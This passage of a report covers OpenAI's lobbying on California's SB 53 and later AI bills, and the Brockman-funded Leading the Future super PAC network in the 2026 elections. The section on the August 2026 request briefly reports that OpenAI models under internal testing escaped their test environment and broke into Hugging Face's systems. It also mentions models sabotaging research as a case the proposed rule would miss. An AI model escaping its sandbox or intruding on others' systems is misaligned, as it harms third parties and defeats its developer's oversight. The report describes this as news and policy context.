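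Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved. Kwon called subpoenas to third parties a normal part of litigation. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode.

Kwon's explanation could justify questions about money and contacts with Musk, but it does not easily justify asking for a lobbyist's correspondence with legislators about a pending bill. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, also linked the subpoena to Calvin's work on California's AI safety law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company's conduct and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

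### What Newsom signed

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. The final text includes a form of deemed compliance much narrower than the one Lehane had requested.

The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, so developers must still publish their frameworks and risk assessments. Signing the EU Code does not count toward compliance, and a private agreement with CAISI does not qualify because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. SB 53 thus adopts a limited version of Lehane's principle and adds enforcement,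 which his proposal lacked.

OpenAI may have had more influence on the rest of the bill. Bordelon wrote that California and New York passed rules largely reflecting the company's preferences after "substantial input" from its lobbyists. OpenAI's effect on specific provisions is unclear. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the late amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for individual edits.

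After the signing, OpenAI praised the law for creating a path toward harmonization with the federal government. It has since listed SB 53 among the laws it supported, though its support began only after the signing. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its latest model release, and OpenAI rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

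### Reverse federalism

By then Lehane had begun treating state laws like SB 53 as useful, since his "reverse federalism" depended on large states passing matching laws. He told Bordelon that the model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates generally consider those laws overly favorable to the industry, especially because they don't let individuals sue.

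He said he had changed course because states such as California were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. New York followed California with the RAISE Act in December 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that also required independent audits, the provision California legislators had removed from SB 53. Even Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

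In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published that July, Lehane (2026) wrote that each state law should contain a safety framework with public risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned states against "mission creep" beyond those elements on frontier safety, and wanted federal experts to handle national security and highly technical reviews. States would remain free to legislate on other subjects, such as child protection and electricity.

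Calvin thought the name was silly. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. States have often passed laws before Congress did. Here, unusually, a company is coordinating the laws that will regulate it, after first asking Congress to override them.

### The August 2026 request

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, as no California rule required it to. SB 53 was written mainly to cover events that kill or injure people or cause enormous damage. The stricter July 2025 draft might not have covered the incident either, because the hacking provision that legislators weakened concerned intruders stealing or altering a developer's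 own model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considered the gap a mistake.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

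The definition closely fits what had happened at Hugging Face and covers little else. For example, it would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's research. Calvin still welcomed the request, because many policymakers had not yet understood that a model can be dangerous before its release.

California does not appear to have acted on it, and the legislative session ended ten days later. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance opposed both because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI had made a similar argument about state rules a year before, but it supported both bills. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading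 AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes the AI laws signed on September 30. It lists no change to SB 53, though it includes safety rules for companies that sell synthetic genes, which OpenAI had also backed. SB 53 does require the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

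OpenAI also sought federal regulation. In *The AI policy window is open*, also published on September 9, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" rules with common testing, independent assessments and incident reporting, which would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. If a model broke into another organization's systems during development, its developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. Lehane said OpenAI had also advocated this requirement in California. In 2025 he had offered the government voluntary testing in return for preemption.

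### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities". The Hugging Face break-in probably explains the August request, which came a month later and deals with that kind of incident. But it can't explain the wider change, because OpenAI had endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois two months before the break-in.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suggested a commercial motive. He said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that smaller developers may be unable to afford monitoring and security staff, so the new rules could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI's 2025 remark about early-stage teams supports his argument. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million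 in revenue, and OpenAI wants federal rules to spare startups too. The rules would therefore protect established companies mainly if lawmakers later extended the requirements to smaller firms, as Kimura assumed. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules* that OpenAI's positions are consistent if one looks at "who holds the pen". On this view, the company has always wanted to help write whichever rules were likely to pass, whether in Congress, in Sacramento or through the EU Code. This explanation fits the sequence of events best, and Lehane came close to admitting it in his remark to Bordelon about what kind of regulation states would choose. But almost any company that lobbies wants to shape the rules, so the theory is little help in judging whether the rules got better. In this case they did. OpenAI first asked California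 to accept a signature in place of the state's own requirements, and later supported audits and mandatory monitoring, both of which would constrain OpenAI as well as its rivals.

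## The Leading the Future super PAC and Greg Brockman's money

While OpenAI lobbied for national AI rules, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, was funding a separate campaign to elect politicians who also wanted them. In August 2025 he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that announced $100 million for political spending, aimed mainly at the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the network.

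### How the network works

The lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, raises nearly all the money. It passes much of it to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes this structure, as part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from election filings.

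The network has an arm for each party, so it can appeal to voters who dislike each other's politicians. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) described a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". AI money also paid for a Texas ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Chris Lehane helped set up. Fairshake raised so much money that opposing the crypto industry looked dangerous, then spent it supporting friendly candidates in both parties and campaigning against a few selected opponents. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, works for Fairshake and runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant.

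At the launch, the two men said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*. In April 2026, they said they would judge candidates by their commitment to "advancing a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In 2025, they had spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

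### Pledges, receipts and spending

Published totals for the network differ widely because they count different things. The $100 million is the amount the network announced, and by April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings for the whole election cycle. The super PACs spent $37.6 million of that supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races. Some of the difference may be money that went to Build American AI, whose income is not public, and some may be pledges that donors never paid.

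Four people gave almost all of the money on record. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025 and another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026, for a total of $50 million. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the lead super PAC had received $75.8 million by June 30, 2026, and these gifts account for $75 million of it. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, which would have brought the four donors' total to the $100 million announced at the launch.

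The network's spending is harder to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were hiding their payments behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The Intercept later traced more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

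Separately from their gift to Leading the Future, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, in the fall of 2025. Until then, Brockman's largest federal contribution had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. In a New Year's Eve post explaining the couple's new interest in politics, he wrote that the country must work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. That explains a gift to an AI group more easily than one to MAGA Inc., unless he considered good relations with the administration part of that effort.

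MAGA Inc. had also received $5 million from Tools for Humanity, another company Sam Altman co-founded, a week before Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center.

### OpenAI's connection to the network

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations".

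Election filings support OpenAI's account of the money, listing the $25 million under the names of Greg and Anna Brockman. The network's spokesman also says it has never received funding from OpenAI. News reports have often failed to separate the couple's money from the company's. For example, Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) named OpenAI as a donor to Think Big. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) said that AI developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", along with Altman, Brockman and other individuals, had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total combines companies with people, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI gave to Leading the Future. The filings cannot rule out a corporate gift to Build American AI, however, and the only evidence against one is an OpenAI spokeswoman's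 statement that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to it.

OpenAI is much less convincing when it distances itself from the network's creation. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PACs and the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto to help lead the network, which neither OpenAI nor the network denied when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement. He has said he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", and that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of the network. A company spokesperson had also said OpenAI gave the network no funding "or any support", which is hard to reconcile with its policy chief's advice on how to build it. The Tech Oversight Project,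 a group critical of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that the "corporate funders all have a say". He may have meant Brockman rather than the company, since he also said his funding came through Leading the Future. That reading would fit the filings, but it would also mean that a senior person in the network did not see Brockman's gift as purely personal.

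OpenAI's staff had pressed for the June statement. At a tense meeting in May, employees asked Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and wrote that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Days later Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous accounts on X under false identities. Fearn reported that by mid-July seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. Democratic organizers had founded this super PAC, with backing from tech workers, partly to counter the network OpenAI's president was funding.

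### The contest over Alex Bores

The network's main target was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. That law requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's SB 53. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Developers that fail to report or make false statements face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

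Bores ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of the whole network's spending against candidates. Some of its ads were unrelated to AI regulation and criticized Bores over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for US immigration authorities. Bores says he left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

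Bores had support from Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Like Leading the Future, the network has a super PAC for each party. Former congressman Brad Carson helps lead its nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", as WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections. Public First Action then sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action has other donors, whom it doesn't have to name, so it may well have honored the condition, but a restricted gift can still free up other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,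 personally gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC.

Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the higher figure. The lower figure is the $21.3 million that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted for both networks, minus Think Big's spending. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million in support of Bores, but that includes super PACs outside Public First, such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists that group separately, with $1.9 million in spending by early June.

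On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's account leaves out the $19 million that super PACs spent in Bores's favor,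 which could have raised his standing just as easily.

Public First also had little to celebrate. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, and the attackers helped elect a candidate who favored the same law.

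By June, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against Bores, the act's co-author. Transformer noted that this followed OpenAI's move toward stronger state laws, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the act. If the network could accept the law, its attack on Bores makes most sense as a warning to other politicians not to regulate AI without the industry's help. White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the message to other candidates mattered more than the seat, because one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. The warning was weak, though, because Lasher won while supporting the same kind of regulation.

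### The November 2026 results

After the New York primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge reported that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and concluded that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

The Fairshake method also includes spending on safe seats, which rewards friendly politicians and produces an impressive record of wins. White calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its most expensive loss was to Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat whose defeat in 2024 had established the group's reputation.

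Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". Reports put the network's spending at between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, part of which went to Graham's primary runoff. The figures probably differ because later filings added to the total. In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan.

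Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Republicans supported by either side of the AI dispute mostly lost. Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own network had spent $960,000 in Alabama on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, who lost in November in a district that legislators had redrawn to favor his party. The network did better in Colorado, where Gabe Evans, the Republican it opposed, lost. Many of the other defeats that White lists in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) involved crypto money or a separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, so they are weak evidence about Leading the Future.

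Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "AI boosters" by its own ratings. That is weak evidence that they lost because of their support for AI. Republicans supported data centers much more than Democrats did, so a strong Democratic year would have unseated many boosters whatever voters thought about AI. A better test would compare how boosters and skeptical Republicans did in equally close districts.

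The evidence of a backlash against data centers is stronger. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where they were not choosing between parties' candidates. In South Carolina, Andrews combined the issue with the cost of living and Graham's loyalty to Trump, so it is impossible to say how much the AI money hurt Graham. He lost despite that money, and most of Leading the Future's other general-election money went to candidates who would probably have won without it.

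### Brockman and Altman on political money

By then Brockman had stopped giving. In February 2026 Leading the Future told the *New York Times* that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In May Brockman told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of the network's choices about where to spend. In June he told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and wrote, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company". The *Times* published the message on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and his own explanation is largely consistent with that. He did not say that he had changed his mind about the network's aims.

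In early October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as an admission, but Altman is not among Leading the Future's listed top donors. He also spoke a month before the general election, when the most expensive test of AI money so far had been the Bores primary.
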